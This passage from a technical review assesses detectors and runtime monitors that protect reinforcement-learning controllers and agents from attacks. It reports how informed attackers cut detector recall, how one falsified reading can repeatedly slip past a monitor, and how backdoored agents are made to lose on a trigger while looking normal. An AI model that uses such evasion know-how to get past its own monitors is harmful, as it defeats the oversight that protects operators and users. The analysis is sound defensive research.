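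All these tests also use the same search algorithm, bound on the shift and safety specification as in training. Xiong and colleagues did not test larger shifts, forces that last for several steps, false sensor readings or attacks from a different search algorithm. They set out to stop unseen attacks, but their evidence covers only new attacks found by the same method, including when the search is run again on the defended controller and can exploit the shield's errors.

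### How much the scores depend on the detector

Xiong and colleagues write that their detectors "precisely classify safe and unsafe states", but they report no precision, recall or false positive rate, and no split of the labelled states into training and test sets. The prevention rate is a poor substitute because it depends on both the detector and the fallback policy. A detector that flagged every state couldn't tell safe states from unsafe ones, but it would still get a high prevention rate if the fallback policy could run the machine by itself.

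Their threshold experiment gives some idea of which machines this applies to. It adds a constant C to the detector's unsafe score, so that the detector labels a state safe only if

safe score > unsafe score + C.

At C = 0, this is the ordinary detector. Xiong and colleagues took the smallest and largest differences between the two scores in the training data and tried evenly spaced values of C between them. The detector flags almost nothing near the bottom of this range and almost everything near the top. For each value, they measured the prevention rate in runs started from the original controller's attack states, and the return (the total reward in a run) in runs started from states around an ordinary trajectory.

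For the helicopter and the jet, more interventions improved safety with no downside. A detector that always fired would probably have protected them about as well as the trained one. Their prevention rates of 100% and 96.4% are therefore evidence that the fallback policy is good, but very weak evidence of how good the detector is.

More interventions also prevented more failures on Ant and HalfCheetah, but they generally lowered the return, and for Ant the drop was dramatic. A detector for these robots has to be selective if the robot is to make progress. The exception was the HalfCheetah controller trained with PPO, which was not well trained to begin with. Its return rose with more interventions because they kept the robot safe.

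Hopper, the humanoid, the pendulum and the platoons did best with C close to zero. The original controller failed under attack when there were too few interventions, and the machine became less safe when there were too many, probably because the fallback policy can't run it safely alone. On these machines, a good prevention rate does require a detector that can tell safe states from unsafe ones to some degree.

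An engineer can normally raise a detector's recall by lowering its threshold and accepting more false alarms. On the humanoid, the additional false alarms are themselves dangerous, so a lower threshold would probably require a new fallback policy, trained with the detector at that threshold.

False alarms at the ordinary threshold appear to reduce return only modestly. Xiong and colleagues ran each machine 1,000 times from randomly shifted starts, with and without the shield, and the average return differed by 5.78%. Random shifts seldom cause failures, so in nearly all of these runs the shield had nothing to prevent. For a robot like Ant, whose return drops sharply when the shield intervenes often, a small change would mean that the detector raises few alarms in normal operation. A small change would not show this for the helicopter and the jet, because interventions don't lower their return.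 The 5.78% is an average over all the controllers, and it could hide a much larger loss for some of them.

### Moving a detector to another controller

The attack transfer experiment gives a rough idea of what happens if engineers keep a detector and replace the controller. On Hopper, 98% of the attack states for the PPO controller also defeat the A2C controller, but only 13% of those for A2C also defeat PPO.

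A perfect detector would flag exactly the states from which its own controller fails. If A2C's perfect detector were used on the PPO controller, 13% of the attack states it flagged would be unsafe for PPO (its precision), and it would flag 98% of the attack states that defeat PPO (its recall). PPO's perfect detector would have 98% precision and 13% recall on the A2C controller.

| Perfect detector for | Moved to | Precision | Recall |
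|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | PPO | 13% | 98% |
| PPO | A2C | 98% | 13% |

With A2C's detector, the fallback policy would keep taking over from the PPO controller in states the controller could have handled, and on Hopper intervening too often is unsafe. With PPO's detector, nearly every alarm on the A2C controller would be correct, so an engineer who looked only at the alarms would find the detector excellent, but the shield would stay off in 87% of the states from which that controller fails.

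These are inferences from the transfer percentages, since Xiong and colleagues did not move any detector from one controller to another. The percentages are also rough, because they come from states that a search selected. If they were exact, the A2C controller would have about 7.5 times as many unsafe states as the PPO controller, but random shifts made it fail only about three times as often. A real detector would also make errors of its own.

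How much a detector would lose when reused on another controller depends on the pair of controllers. Attack states for the Hopper controller trained with TRPO, another common algorithm, defeat the A2C controller 97% of the time but the PPO controller only 23%. Attack states for the HalfCheetah controller trained with SAC seldom defeat the other HalfCheetah controllers, so the SAC controller's detector would mostly raise false alarms on them. Attack states carry over better between the Ant controllers, so Ant is the most promising robot for reusing a detector. All these comparisons are between controllers trained with different algorithms. Briefly retraining a controller with the same algorithm might change its failures less.

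The fallback policy would have trouble too, because it learned to bring the robot back to states that the detector labels safe, meaning safe for the old controller. The new controller might fail from those states, and then the shield would hand control back at the wrong moment even if the fallback policy had worked as trained.

### A detector of false readings

Two years later, the same group published a defence against false sensor readings that needs no recorded failures to train its detector (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022). In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, the detector learns what normal readings look like. When it flags a reading, a second network, the denoiser, estimates the true one and passes it to the original controller, so the defence doesn't use a fallback policy.

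The detector is a variational autoencoder. One half of the network compresses the recent observations into a short code with some randomness in it, and the other half reconstructs the observations from the code. The group trained it on 10,000 or 20,000 normal runs per robot, each 1,000 steps long, so it became good at reconstructing normal sequences and had no practice with anything else. At each step, the detector compares the observation o with its reconstruction o′ and fires if

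max |oᵢ − oᵢ′| > threshold,

where the maximum runs over all the sensor variables i. A single variable that doesn't fit the recent history is enough to raise an alarm.

The denoiser has the same structure but needs examples of false readings paired with true ones. Xiong and colleagues produced these by applying two attacks to the recorded normal data, without running the robot under attack. The opposite attack changes a reading to move the controller's action as far as possible from its original choice. The Q-function attack searches for the reading that leads to the action with the lowest estimated future reward. Two further attacks, a trained adversary and one guided by a motion planner, require the robot to run under attack, so the group used them only for testing.

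The tests covered ten controllers, two for each of five simulated robots. Under the four attacks, one humanoid controller earned a total reward of between 420 and 585 without the defence and between 4,042 and 5,130 with it. With the defence on and no attack, it earned 5,438. Other results were much weaker. One Ant controller earned 5,538 without an attack but only 1,042 under the Q-function attack, even though the denoiser had been trained on that attack.

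The held-out attacks were no harder for the defence than the familiar ones. With the defence on, a held-out attack did the most damage for four of the ten controllers and a familiar attack for the other six. This is encouraging, but all four attacks falsify the same readings within the same bounds. Also, although the detector's network was trained only on normal readings, the group chose its threshold so that it would miss almost no attacks, which requires attacked data.

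Unlike the 2020 paper, this one includes error rates for the detector. In normal operation, the worst detector was right 95% of the time, so it wrongly flagged about 50 readings in a 1,000-step run. That would be a lot for a shield, but here a false alarm only replaces a true reading with an estimate that is usually close to it, and the defended controllers kept 91% to 100% of their normal reward. Under attack, the detectors missed fewer than 4% of the false readings. Their F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, were above 0.94 except for one Hopper controller, which scored 0.82 and 0.88 under two of the attacks. Since that controller's detector missed almost nothing, its precision under those attacks was roughly 70% and 79%.

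The group compared its defence with ATLA, a method that trains the controller itself against a learned attacker. Six of the ten defended controllers earned more reward than ATLA's on average over the four attacks, and five did better under the worst attack. The two methods were therefore about equally good under attack, but ATLA's controllers earned less when there was no attack.

A detector that catches most false readings can still miss dangerous states. If someone shoves the robot, its sensors correctly report an unusual posture. The detector may not flag the readings, because they are consistent with each other, or it may flag them because normal runs contain no such posture. If it flags them, the denoiser could replace correct readings of a stumble with readings typical of normal walking, and the controller would not try to recover. The 2022 experiments include no physical attacks, so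 they don't show how often this would happen. They also measure reward, not falls.

### Attackers who know about the detector

The new search on the 2020 shield was already an informed black-box attack. Xiong and colleagues gave the attacker more information in 2022. They reran all four attacks in versions that took the detector and denoiser into account, and compared the defended controllers' rewards with those they had earned when the attacker didn't know about the defence.

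Across the 40 combinations of controller and attack, the change in reward ranged from a 28% loss to a 63% gain. The reward fell in 16 combinations, rose in 23, and stayed the same in one. On average it rose by about 3%, so knowing about the defence made the attacks slightly less effective.

The group explains that the attacker has to fool two things at once and that the randomness in the networks makes this harder. That may be true, but an informed attacker can still use the old attack, so the best attack available to it does at least as much damage as the uninformed one. Where the reward rose by 63%, the search must have missed a better attack that the group had already run, and it may have missed better attacks in the other cases too. The 28% loss is therefore the least that an informed attacker could achieve against this defence, and the true figure could be much higher.

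There is good reason for this suspicion. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors for image classifiers and defeated all of them when the attacker knew about the detectors. The US standards institute NIST (2025) still describes detection as no easier than other defences.

Detectors for reinforcement learning agents have held up somewhat better in the few existing experiments. *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, 2023) studied agents that play Atari games from the screen image while an attacker makes tiny changes to the image. The detector nudges the image slightly and measures how the agent's confidence in its chosen action changes, a method that requires no training on attacks.

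Let J(s) be the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent gives to its preferred action at image s, so that J is low when the agent is confident. For a small nudge η, the detector computes

L = J(s + η) − J(s) − ∇J(s)·η.

The last two terms subtract the straight-line prediction from s, so L measures how strongly J curves. On ordinary images, L is usually clearly negative. An attack searches near one particular image and tends to stop where no small step brings a large further improvement. Strong downward curvature would offer such a step, so L should be higher at attacked images. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen prove a version of this assuming the search ends at a local minimum, which they acknowledge real attacks don't always reach. To set the threshold, they record L during a normal run and flag any image whose value is too many standard deviations from the average.

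Researchers set the detector's threshold for a false positive rate of 1% and measured its recall in seven games, first against one of the strongest standard attacks and then against an attacker who knew about the detector.

| Game | Recall, uninformed attack | Recall, informed attack |
|---|---|---|
| RiverRaid | 91.0% | 65.0% |
| RoadRunner | 98.8% | 84.9% |
| Alien | 94.5% | 44.5% |
| Seaquest | 72.3% | 38.1% |
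| Boxing | 85.6% | 71.0% |
| Pong | 85.0% | 71.2% |
| Robotank | 71.3% | 65.7% |

Once the attacker knew about the detector, the average share of attacked images it caught (its recall) fell from about 86% to 63%. Results differed a lot between games, and a game's recall before that was a poor guide to its recall afterwards. Alien, for example, went from the second-highest recall to the second-lowest.

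Attacks that were harder to detect made the agent choose a bad action less often. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen considered only informed attacks that kept at least 90% of their effect on the agent's performance. An attacker who accepted a weaker effect could have lowered recall below the figures in the table.

They had earlier tried a different informed attack, which reduced an older detector's recall to between 0.6% and 1.6% in six games, while their own detector still caught between 86% and 99% of the attacked images. If they had stopped there, their detector would have looked almost immune. The next attack cut its recall in Seaquest from 95.5% to 38.1%. A recall figure for informed attacks therefore shows only how a detector performs against the best attack tried so far.

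Treating measured recall as the chance of catching the next attack is also risky. *Runtime assurance* means using a monitor to switch a machine to a trusted backup controller. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), on learned controllers for mobile phone networks, points out that the known guarantees assume a monitor that makes either no errors or random ones. An attacker who finds one falsified reading that gets past the monitor can keep using it, and the monitor may then miss every attack even if its measured recall was high.

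The most recent of these experiments tests for backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in an agent during training. The agent plays normally until a trigger appears, then loses on purpose. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) fits a Gaussian process to 20,000 episodes of an agent's normal behaviour and flags any step at which the model's uncertainty is high. Over seven games, the detector's average AUROC was about 0.86. This is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoor step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal step. Against one newer attack, its recall was 75% on Pong and 80% on Breakout, at false positive rates of about 10%. In a long run, that many false alarms would rule out a shield whose fallback policy performs poorly or is unsafe.

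In two two-player games, Guo and Huang then let the attacker use the Gaussian process to choose backdoor actions that would look normal. When the attacker tampered with 20% of the training data, the usual amount, the backdoor didn't work at all. It began to work only when the attacker tampered with more than 40%, and by then the agent played noticeably worse without the trigger and the detector's uncertainty was again well above normal.

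This attacker has a harder job than someone who disturbs a finished controller. The agent has to learn the backdoor during training, and actions that look almost normal are hard to tie to a trigger and may not be bad enough to lose the game. An attacker who shoves a humanoid or falsifies its readings exploits a weakness the controller already has.

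## Tests on labelled states: how precisely safe and unsafe are separated

To measure a detector's recall and false positive rate, engineers need test states whose correct labels they know. Xiong and colleagues' prevention rates can't replace such a test, because they also depend on the fallback policy. Other researchers have tested the classifier alone, often with scores above 99%, but their test states came from random sampling or ordinary runs, not from an attacker.

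### Labels from a model checker

Phan, Paoletti and colleagues (*Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems*, 2018) trained neural networks to predict whether a machine can reach a violation from a given state within a time limit T. They labelled a state positive if it can, and left out violation states because those are positive by definition. If the machine is deterministic, a positive state in their data is therefore a pre-failure state whose failure comes within T.

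A hybrid system combines continuous motion with discrete modes. The cruise controller in their tests has three continuous variables and six modes, including two levels of braking, and its model sometimes permits more than one next mode. A state is positive if any permitted sequence of modes leads from it to a violation. This is closer to a worst-case definition than Xiong and colleagues' labels, which record what happened in one run.

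For deterministic machines, Phan and colleagues labelled each state by running a simulator forward from it. For other machines, they used a model checker, a program that tries to prove statements about everything a model can do. It first tries to prove that no violation is reachable and, if that fails, that one is reachable. Both attempts can fail because the program has finite numerical precision, but this never happened in their tests. Labelling each state separately avoids a flaw in the 2020 method, which marked a pendulum as unsafe even after it had swung back toward upright.

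The choice of test states matters as much as the labels. Uniform sampling gives every state the same chance of selection, so if few states are unsafe, the network gets too few positive examples. For balanced sampling, Phan and colleagues start from violation states, run the equations of motion backwards, and collect the states the machine could have passed through before failing. They then add safe states until the two classes are the same size. Dynamics-aware sampling uses states that the machine visits in random runs from its normal starting region, so its samples are the closest to what a detector would be given in use.

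The six benchmarks were a nerve cell's electrical activity, a pendulum on a cart, a quadcopter, the cruise controller, the air-fuel control of a car engine (the powertrain), and a helicopter with 29 variables. The main network had three hidden layers of only ten units each. Phan and colleagues trained it on 20,000 states and tested it on another 10,000.

They give false negatives and false positives as shares of all test states. Half the states in the balanced test sets are unsafe, so doubling these shares gives the miss rate among unsafe states and the false positive rate among safe ones. The table shows the converted rates.

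| Benchmark | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve cell | 99.83% | 99.76% | 0.10% |
| Pendulum | 99.89% | 100% | 0.22% |
| Quadcopter | 99.82% | 99.92% | 0.28% |
| Cruise control | 99.94% | 100% | 0.12% |
| Powertrain | 97.20% | 98.28% | 3.88% |
| Helicopter | 98.24% | 98.42% | 1.94% |

With a million uniformly sampled training states, accuracy rose to 99.25% on the powertrain and 99.92% on the helicopter. The best classifier for each benchmark had an accuracy between 99.25% and 99.98%, and false negatives made up at most 0.33% of all test states. These are good results, but they depend on how common unsafe states are. If only 2% of states were unsafe, the powertrain network in the table would have a precision of about 34%.

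The task is also easy on some of the systems. Copying the label of the nearest training state correctly labelled 97.0% to 99.7% of uniformly sampled states on the nerve cell, pendulum, quadcopter and cruise controller. Most states of these systems apparently lie well inside the safe or the unsafe region, where almost any classifier would label them correctly. The same method reached only 71% on the powertrain and 67% on the helicopter, so the networks' scores on those two are more impressive.

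When Phan and colleagues switched to testing on states that the machine visits in use, and added such states to the training data, accuracy on the powertrain rose from 96.68% to 100%. They attribute the rise to the visited states being easy to classify. On the cruise controller, accuracy fell from 99.95% to 99.14%, which is about 17 times as many errors. They report only accuracy for this test. Samples of visited states typically contain very few states of one class, so even a perfect score may be based on only a few unsafe states.

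A single accuracy figure also does not show where the errors are. *How to Learn a Model Checker* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2017), which describes an earlier version of the method, includes a region-by-region evaluation so that engineers can see in which parts of the state space they can rely on the classifier.

### How the accuracy was certified

A score on 10,000 states only estimates the true accuracy. To certify that the true accuracy was at least 99.7%, Phan and colleagues used a sequential test, which draws fresh states one at a time and stops once the evidence is strong enough. It compares two hypotheses, that the accuracy is 99.8% and that it is 99.6%, and allows a 1% chance of error in either direction.

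The test divides the likelihood of the results so far under the lower accuracy by their likelihood under the higher one. A correct answer multiplies this ratio by 0.996/0.998, which barely changes it, while a wrong answer doubles it (0.004/0.002). The classifier passes when the ratio drops below about 0.0101. This takes about 2,290 states if there are no errors, and each error takes about 346 more correct answers to offset. The nerve cell network needed 5,800 states to pass, which corresponds to roughly ten errors.

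The main network passed this test on four benchmarks, and it also passed a similar test that false negatives made up less than 0.2% of all states. Phan and colleagues left out the powertrain and the helicopter because the networks trained on 20,000 states were clearly not accurate enough. The certificate applies only to states sampled in the same way as those in the test, so it doesn't cover a state that someone picked because the network misclassifies it.

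### Searching for unsafe states that the network misses

Phan and colleagues also searched for such states to train on. Let F(s) be the network's output, between 0 and 1, and b(s) the true label, which is 1 for an unsafe state. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines its best candidates, used full knowledge of the network to look for states with a large difference |F(s) − b(s)|. The researchers added the missed unsafe states to the training data, retrained the network, and repeated the search until it found no more.

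On the nerve cell, quadcopter and helicopter, the search initially found hundreds or thousands of unsafe states that the networks had missed. In the random tests of 10,000 states, the same kind of network had missed about 12 on the nerve cell and 4 on the quadcopter. After five to ten rounds of retraining, the search found none, and false positives had risen only slightly.

The powertrain was much harder. The search found about 70 missed states per round and was still finding them after 150 rounds. Retraining cut false negatives from 0.33% to 0.15% of all test states but raised false positives from 0.48% to 2.89%, adding about 13 false alarms for every miss it removed. Simply lowering the network's alarm threshold from 0.5 to 0.34 achieved most of that reduction, bringing false negatives down to 0.21%, and added only about two false alarms per miss removed.

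Phan and colleagues prove that the retraining eventually removes all misses, but the proof assumes that the search always finds a missed state if one exists. A genetic algorithm doesn't guarantee this. Because the state space is continuous, the set of missed states is either empty or infinite, and both the search and a random test could fail to find a small remaining region of them.

### Noisy and partial observations

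The 2018 networks received the machine's full and exact state, which real sensors rarely provide. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2021) replaced it with a short sequence of noisy measurements in *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability*. For the pendulum, the classifier received only a noisy reading of the energy. For a model of enzyme reactions, it received six of the seven variables, excluding the one whose limit defines a violation.

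They compared an end-to-end network, which predicts the label directly from the measurements, with a two-step design, in which one network reconstructs the sequence of states, another classifies it, and the two then train together. The two-step design was usually better. On the pendulum, its accuracy was 98.42%, compared with 96.27% for the end-to-end network. The 2018 pendulum network, which had the full state, reached 99.98%. The angle limits and test states differed, so the gap of about two to four percentage points is only a rough estimate of how much the missing information reduced accuracy. On the helicopter, accuracy fell very little, to 99.84%, because the specification concerns altitude, which the sensor measured.

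These figures come from independently sampled sequences. When Cairoli and colleagues trained and tested on overlapping windows from longer runs, the two-step design's accuracy on the pendulum fell to 91.47%, which means it made more than five times as many errors. Its lowest accuracy was 90.37%, on the nerve cell. The end-to-end network's accuracy fell less, and it was now the more accurate design on four of the six systems. One likely reason for the drop is that the training windows came from only 5,000 starting states instead of 50,000, so they covered the state space poorly. A detector in use always receives consecutive measurements, so the lower figures are more relevant.

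Cairoli and colleagues added a second classifier that rejects predictions likely to be wrong, based on how well a new case fits earlier labelled cases. For the two-step design on the pendulum, it caught 91% of the errors and rejected 10% of all predictions. On the overlapping windows, it rejected 31% of predictions. A shield would need a rule for steps where the prediction is rejected. If it handed control to the fallback policy each time, it would intervene in almost a third of all steps.

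They also raised the variance of the sensor noise in a three-tank water system from 0.01 to 0.25 without retraining. Accuracy fell, and the second classifier rejected more predictions but caught a smaller share of the errors. They suggest that a rising rejection rate could be a warning that conditions have changed. This could work for a worn sensor, but an attacker could look for false readings that the second classifier accepts.

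### Predicting an episode's outcome from Q-values

A detector can also use the controller's own estimates of future reward. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023, revised 2024) describes such a detector for controllers that choose among a few actions by comparing Q-values. Q(s, a) is the controller's estimate of the total future reward if it takes action a in state s.

The detector treats two states as equivalent if their Q-values fall into the same intervals of width d. Formally, states s and s′ belong to the same abstract state if, for every action a,

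⌈Q(s, a)/d⌉ = ⌈Q(s′, a)/d⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Suppose d is 0.11 and a state has Q-values of 5.02 for moving left and 4.81 for moving right. Dividing and rounding up gives 46 and 44. A state with values of 5.05 and 4.78 also gives 46 and 44, so the detector can't distinguish the two. A state with 5.08 and 4.81 gives 47 and 44 and belongs to another group. (The Q-values are invented.)

Zolfagharian and colleagues ran their tests on three tasks. In Cart-Pole, a cart balances a pole and must not leave its track. In Mountain-Car, a weak car rocks back and forth to climb a hill and must not cross the left border. In Highway Driving, a car must avoid collisions. The grouping reduced about 425,000 recorded Cart-Pole states to 1,659 abstract states, and about 116,000 Highway Driving states to 136.

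The detector represents an episode, meaning one complete run, as a list of ones and zeros that shows which abstract states have occurred so far. It ignores their order. A random forest then estimates the probability that the episode will end in a violation. With X as the average estimate of the m trees and σ as the standard deviation between trees, the 95% confidence interval is

X ± 1.96·σ/√m.

The detector raises an alarm when the upper end of this interval reaches 50%. Zolfagharian and colleagues also tried the average or the lower end instead.

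The interval measures disagreement between trees that all learned from the same episodes, so it is less informative than it looks. If each tree voted yes or no, using the upper end of the interval in a forest of 100 trees would amount to lowering the alarm threshold from 50% of the votes to about 40%. Adding trees would narrow the interval even if the forest were wrong about an unfamiliar kind of failure.

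The training data came from running each finished controller from random starting states. The data contained 215 unsafe episodes out of 2,200 for Cart-Pole, 279 out of 2,200 for Mountain-Car and 222 out of 4,000 for Highway Driving. Each test set had 1,000 new episodes. The table gives the results when the alarm rule uses the upper end of the interval. The percentages are calculated from the counts, assuming the violations caught and the false alarms come from the same set of alarms.

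| Task | Unsafe episodes | Caught | False alarms | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 99 | 99 | 11 | 100% | 90% | 1.2% |
| Mountain-Car | 132 | 132 | 2 | 100% | 99% | 0.2% |
| Highway Driving | 59 | 40 | 46 | 68% | 47% | 4.9% |

For Highway Driving, Zolfagharian and colleagues report a precision of 96.3% and a recall of 96.6% from step 10 onward. These are averages over the safe and unsafe classes, weighted by class size. About 94% of the episodes were safe, so the averages mostly reflect how well the detector recognises safe driving. The detector missed 19 of the 59 collisions, whereas a recall of 96.6% for collisions alone would mean missing about 2.

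### Early alarms and accurate alarms

At the start of an episode, the detector has seen very few abstract states. Waiting gives it more evidence but leaves less time to act. *Progress Probes P²* (2026), which concerns robots controlled by models that combine vision and language, expresses this trade-off with two quantities. Let T be the step at which the monitor's score first exceeds its threshold, and H the maximum length of the task. Then

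false positive rate = P(T ≤ H | the run succeeds),

mean detection time = E[T | the run fails and T ≤ H].

A good monitor keeps both low. Lowering the threshold can only make T earlier in any run, but it also increases the number of successful runs that cross it. Zolfagharian and colleagues' three alarm rules show how large the effect is in practice.

| Task | Alarm rule | Average step of alarm | Average steps left | False alarms |
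|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | Upper end | 41 | 105 | 11 |
| Cart-Pole | Average | 49 | 96 | 2 |
| Cart-Pole | Lower end | 57 | 83 | 0 |
| Mountain-Car | Upper end | 21 | 74 | 2 |
| Mountain-Car | Average | 33 | 63 | 1 |
| Mountain-Car | Lower end | 44 | 51 | 1 |
| Highway Driving | Upper end | 4.0 | 3.1 | 46 |
| Highway Driving | Average | 4.2 | 2.9 | 40 |
| Highway Driving | Lower end | 3.6 | 3.0 | 38 |

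Zolfagharian and colleagues prefer the upper end on all three tasks. This is debatable on Cart-Pole, where it gains eight steps over the average but adds nine false alarms. The average already leaves 96 steps, which is probably plenty for a fallback policy to stop a cart. On Highway Driving, the choice of rule makes little difference because only about three steps remain with any rule, and sometimes only one.

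On Highway Driving, the strictest rule also has the earliest average alarm, even though the lower end of an interval can't reach 50% before the upper end does. This is probably because the average includes only violations that the detector caught. A strict rule misses some of the harder cases, where an alarm would have come late, so its average is earlier. The mean detection time in *Progress Probes* has the same weakness, because it leaves out failed runs in which the monitor never fires. Mean detection time should always be reported with recall.

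More detailed input didn't remove the trade-off. When the forest was also given the number of times each abstract state had occurred, it classified Highway episodes better from about step 20. But with the upper-end rule, false alarms rose from 46 to 67, and the average alarm came two steps later. Zolfagharian and colleagues compared the alarm rules, and thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%, on the same 1,000 episodes per task they used for the main scores, so the scores of the chosen settings are slightly optimistic.

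The very early alarms on Mountain-Car probably depend on the controller's tendency to fail in the same way. In the unsafe episode that Zolfagharian and colleagues examined, the car first gained momentum in the opposite direction from that in the safe episodes, and later rolled back too fast to stop at the border. The detector can recognise this pattern long before there is any physical danger. If an attack pushed the car over the border in a run that had started normally, the early part of the episode would not show this pattern.

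### Monitors that learn a Markov model

The classifiers described so far learn to map their input directly to a label. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, instead learn a model of the machine and its surroundings, then compute the risk from that model. They use a hidden Markov model, which has a finite set of states, a probability for each transition between them, and a probability for each sensor reading in each state. The monitor receives only the readings, from which it computes the probability of each current state. It then averages the states' chances of a violation within the next h steps, weighted by those probabilities.

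The transition probabilities are estimates, and estimates for rarely visited states are poor. Skurka and colleagues therefore learn an interval for each probability. Suppose an interval starts at 0.01 to 0.99 and has the weight of ten observations. If the machine then passes through the state 90 times and makes a particular transition 9 times, the new interval runs from

(10·0.01 + 9)/100 = 0.091 to (10·0.99 + 9)/100 = 0.189.

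If it passes through the state only 5 times and makes the transition once, the interval is 0.07 to 0.73. (The counts are invented.) The monitor reports the highest risk that any probabilities within the intervals allow, so its estimates are most conservative where it has the least data. The learning program can also collect extra runs from the parts of the model where the risk is still uncertain.

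Skurka and colleagues tested learned monitors on a plane landing near ground vehicles, two robots avoiding each other, and the board game snakes and ladders. They compared each monitor with an ideal one that uses the true probabilities. The ideal monitor also makes errors, because the readings don't fully reveal the state, so the comparison separates errors due to imperfect learning from errors that no monitor could avoid.

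On all but the largest models and a simplified version of snakes and ladders, the interval monitor missed fewer unsafe cases at every alarm threshold than an ideal monitor with perfect knowledge. It missed fewer because it overestimates risk, yet its false positive rate stayed close to the ideal monitor's. A monitor that used single estimated probabilities instead of intervals underestimated the risk in almost half of the cases in one robot benchmark, though usually by a small amount.

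Skurka and colleagues also tested Cairoli and colleagues' method, which was much less accurate here. They attribute this to the method being designed for deterministic systems. The 2021 scores of up to 99.8% therefore don't hold for a machine whose surroundings behave randomly, even when no one is attacking it.

On the two largest airport models that the interval method could handle, with thousands of states, none of the learned monitors came close to the ideal one. The method didn't finish within 12 hours on a third model, which had 21,520 states. It also requires engineers to specify the states and possible transitions in advance, which would be very hard for a humanoid with 47 continuous variables.

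*SafetyDrift* (2026) reports more exact error figures for another Markov monitor, although this one tracks language-model agents, not physical controllers. It detected 94.7% of violations, with a false positive rate of 11.8%, and warned of them 3.7 steps ahead on average. A judge that rated each step, given the last three steps as context, detected 57.9% with a false positive rate of 47.1%. The judge could detect that an agent had accessed sensitive data, but had no estimate of how often such access later led to a violation. The Markov monitor worked best with thresholds between 0.4 and 0.5. Lower thresholds produced many false alarms, and higher ones missed violations.

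### Why the scores can't be ranked

It would be misleading to rank these detectors by their scores, because the tests count different things.

| Design | Source of the labels | Unsafe share of the test set | What counts as one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues (2018) | Model checker or simulator | 50% with balanced sampling | One state |
| Cairoli and colleagues | Simulator | Depends on the sampled starting states | A short sequence of measurements |
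| Zolfagharian and colleagues | Outcomes of the controller's own runs | 5.9–13.2% | One episode |
| Skurka and colleagues | Risk computed from the true model | Depends on the benchmark's probabilities | A sequence of readings |

Labels from a model checker cover every behaviour that the model permits, but they are only as accurate as the model. Labelling states from the controller's own runs requires no equations, but each label reflects a single run, and the unsafe examples include only failures that occurred in those runs.

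Whether errors are counted per state or per episode matters even more. The 2018 pendulum network's false positive rate of 0.22% per state is lower than the Cart-Pole detector's 1.2% per episode, but it means an average of 0.44 false alarms over a run of 200 steps, while the 1.2% already covers all the steps of an episode. Per-state recall is the stricter measure, since one timely alarm per run is enough.

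### States chosen by an attacker

A good classifier makes most of its errors near the boundary between safe and unsafe states. Suppose that 1% of uniformly sampled states lie in a narrow band around the boundary, and that the classifier is right on 80% of these and all of the rest. Its overall accuracy is then 99.8%. Its accuracy is only 80% against an attacker whose states all lie in the band, and may be close to zero if the attacker can search the band for errors.

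An attacker has good reason to target states in that band even if they don't know about the detector. Xiong and colleagues' attacks, for example, all start very close to a safe run. Uniform sampling rarely picks such states, which helps explain why Phan and colleagues' search found so many more misses than their random tests.

Another weakness of Zolfagharian and colleagues' detector is that it ignores any abstract state that didn't occur in training and estimates risk from the rest of the episode. They considered stopping the machine when it reached such a state, but chose to ignore these states because ordinary episodes contained only a few. This choice is dangerous under attack, because if a disturbance drives the controller into such states, the list of ones and zeros stops changing, and so does the estimated risk.

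The interval monitor handles unfamiliar states best, because it assigns them a high risk. In a benchmark with sections that the system almost never enters, the monitor without intervals badly underestimated some high risks, while the interval monitor overestimated them. But the intervals describe how often transitions occur in normal operation. An attacker can force a transition that normally occurs once in a thousand steps to occur every time, and then the true risk may be far above the highest value the intervals allow.

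Finally, a simulator labels a state "safe" if the machine will avoid a violation as long as nobody disturbs it again. A humanoid may therefore fall from a correctly labelled state if the attacker pushes it a second time. Engineers could instead model the attacker's possible disturbances, just as the cruise controller's model permits several next modes, and label a state unsafe if any sequence of disturbances leads to a violation. The model checker would then have to examine many more behaviours, and the detector would label many more states unsafe, including some from which an undisturbed robot would keep walking.

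## Experiments that leave out a kind of attack

Xiong and colleagues' 2020 tests used only fresh attacks. Held-out attacks are usually a harder test.

Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022), in *A False Sense of Security?*, examined machine-learning detectors for attacks on industrial control networks, a field with published detection rates above 99%. When they left individual types of attack out of the training data, the detection rate for some of those types fell to between 3.2% and 14.7%. The high published rates typically come from splitting one dataset at random into training and test sets. Both sets then contain examples of every type, so a detector can score well by learning only what each known attack looks like.

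Kus and colleagues used two designs. In one, they left out a single type of attack and trained on the rest. In the other, they trained on a single type and tested on the others, which is harder because the training data is much less varied.

The experiments below involve drones, cars, a power grid and a water plant. None tests a detector of pre-failure states for a reinforcement-learning controller, so their results apply to such a detector only by analogy.

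### How ASGARD repairs a drone's commands

Salehi and Pattabiraman (2026), in *ASGARD*, protect a simulated quadcopter that flies to a series of waypoints. At every step, its controller outputs four commands. Pitch moves the drone forward or backward, roll moves it sideways, thrust moves it up or down, and gain scales its overall speed. The attacker overwrites these commands in memory after the controller has computed them. If a is the original command, the attacker replaces it with

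a′ = a + b,

where b is a bias that the attacker chooses.

The defence is a small neural network, called the monitor, between the controller and the motors. At every step it estimates the original command and sends that estimate to the motors, rather than raising an alarm or handing control to a fallback policy.

Training has two phases. In the teacher phase, the simulator provides information that a real drone would not have, such as which command is under attack, how large the bias is and how long it lasts. An encoder compresses this information and the drone's physical state into a short code l of 15 numbers. The controller chooses its command from the code, so a = π(l). A predictor uses the code to estimate ŝ, the state that the drone should reach next if nobody interferes. The monitor receives the code, the possibly corrupted command and the predicted state, and outputs a corrected command:

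ã = M(l, a′, ŝ).

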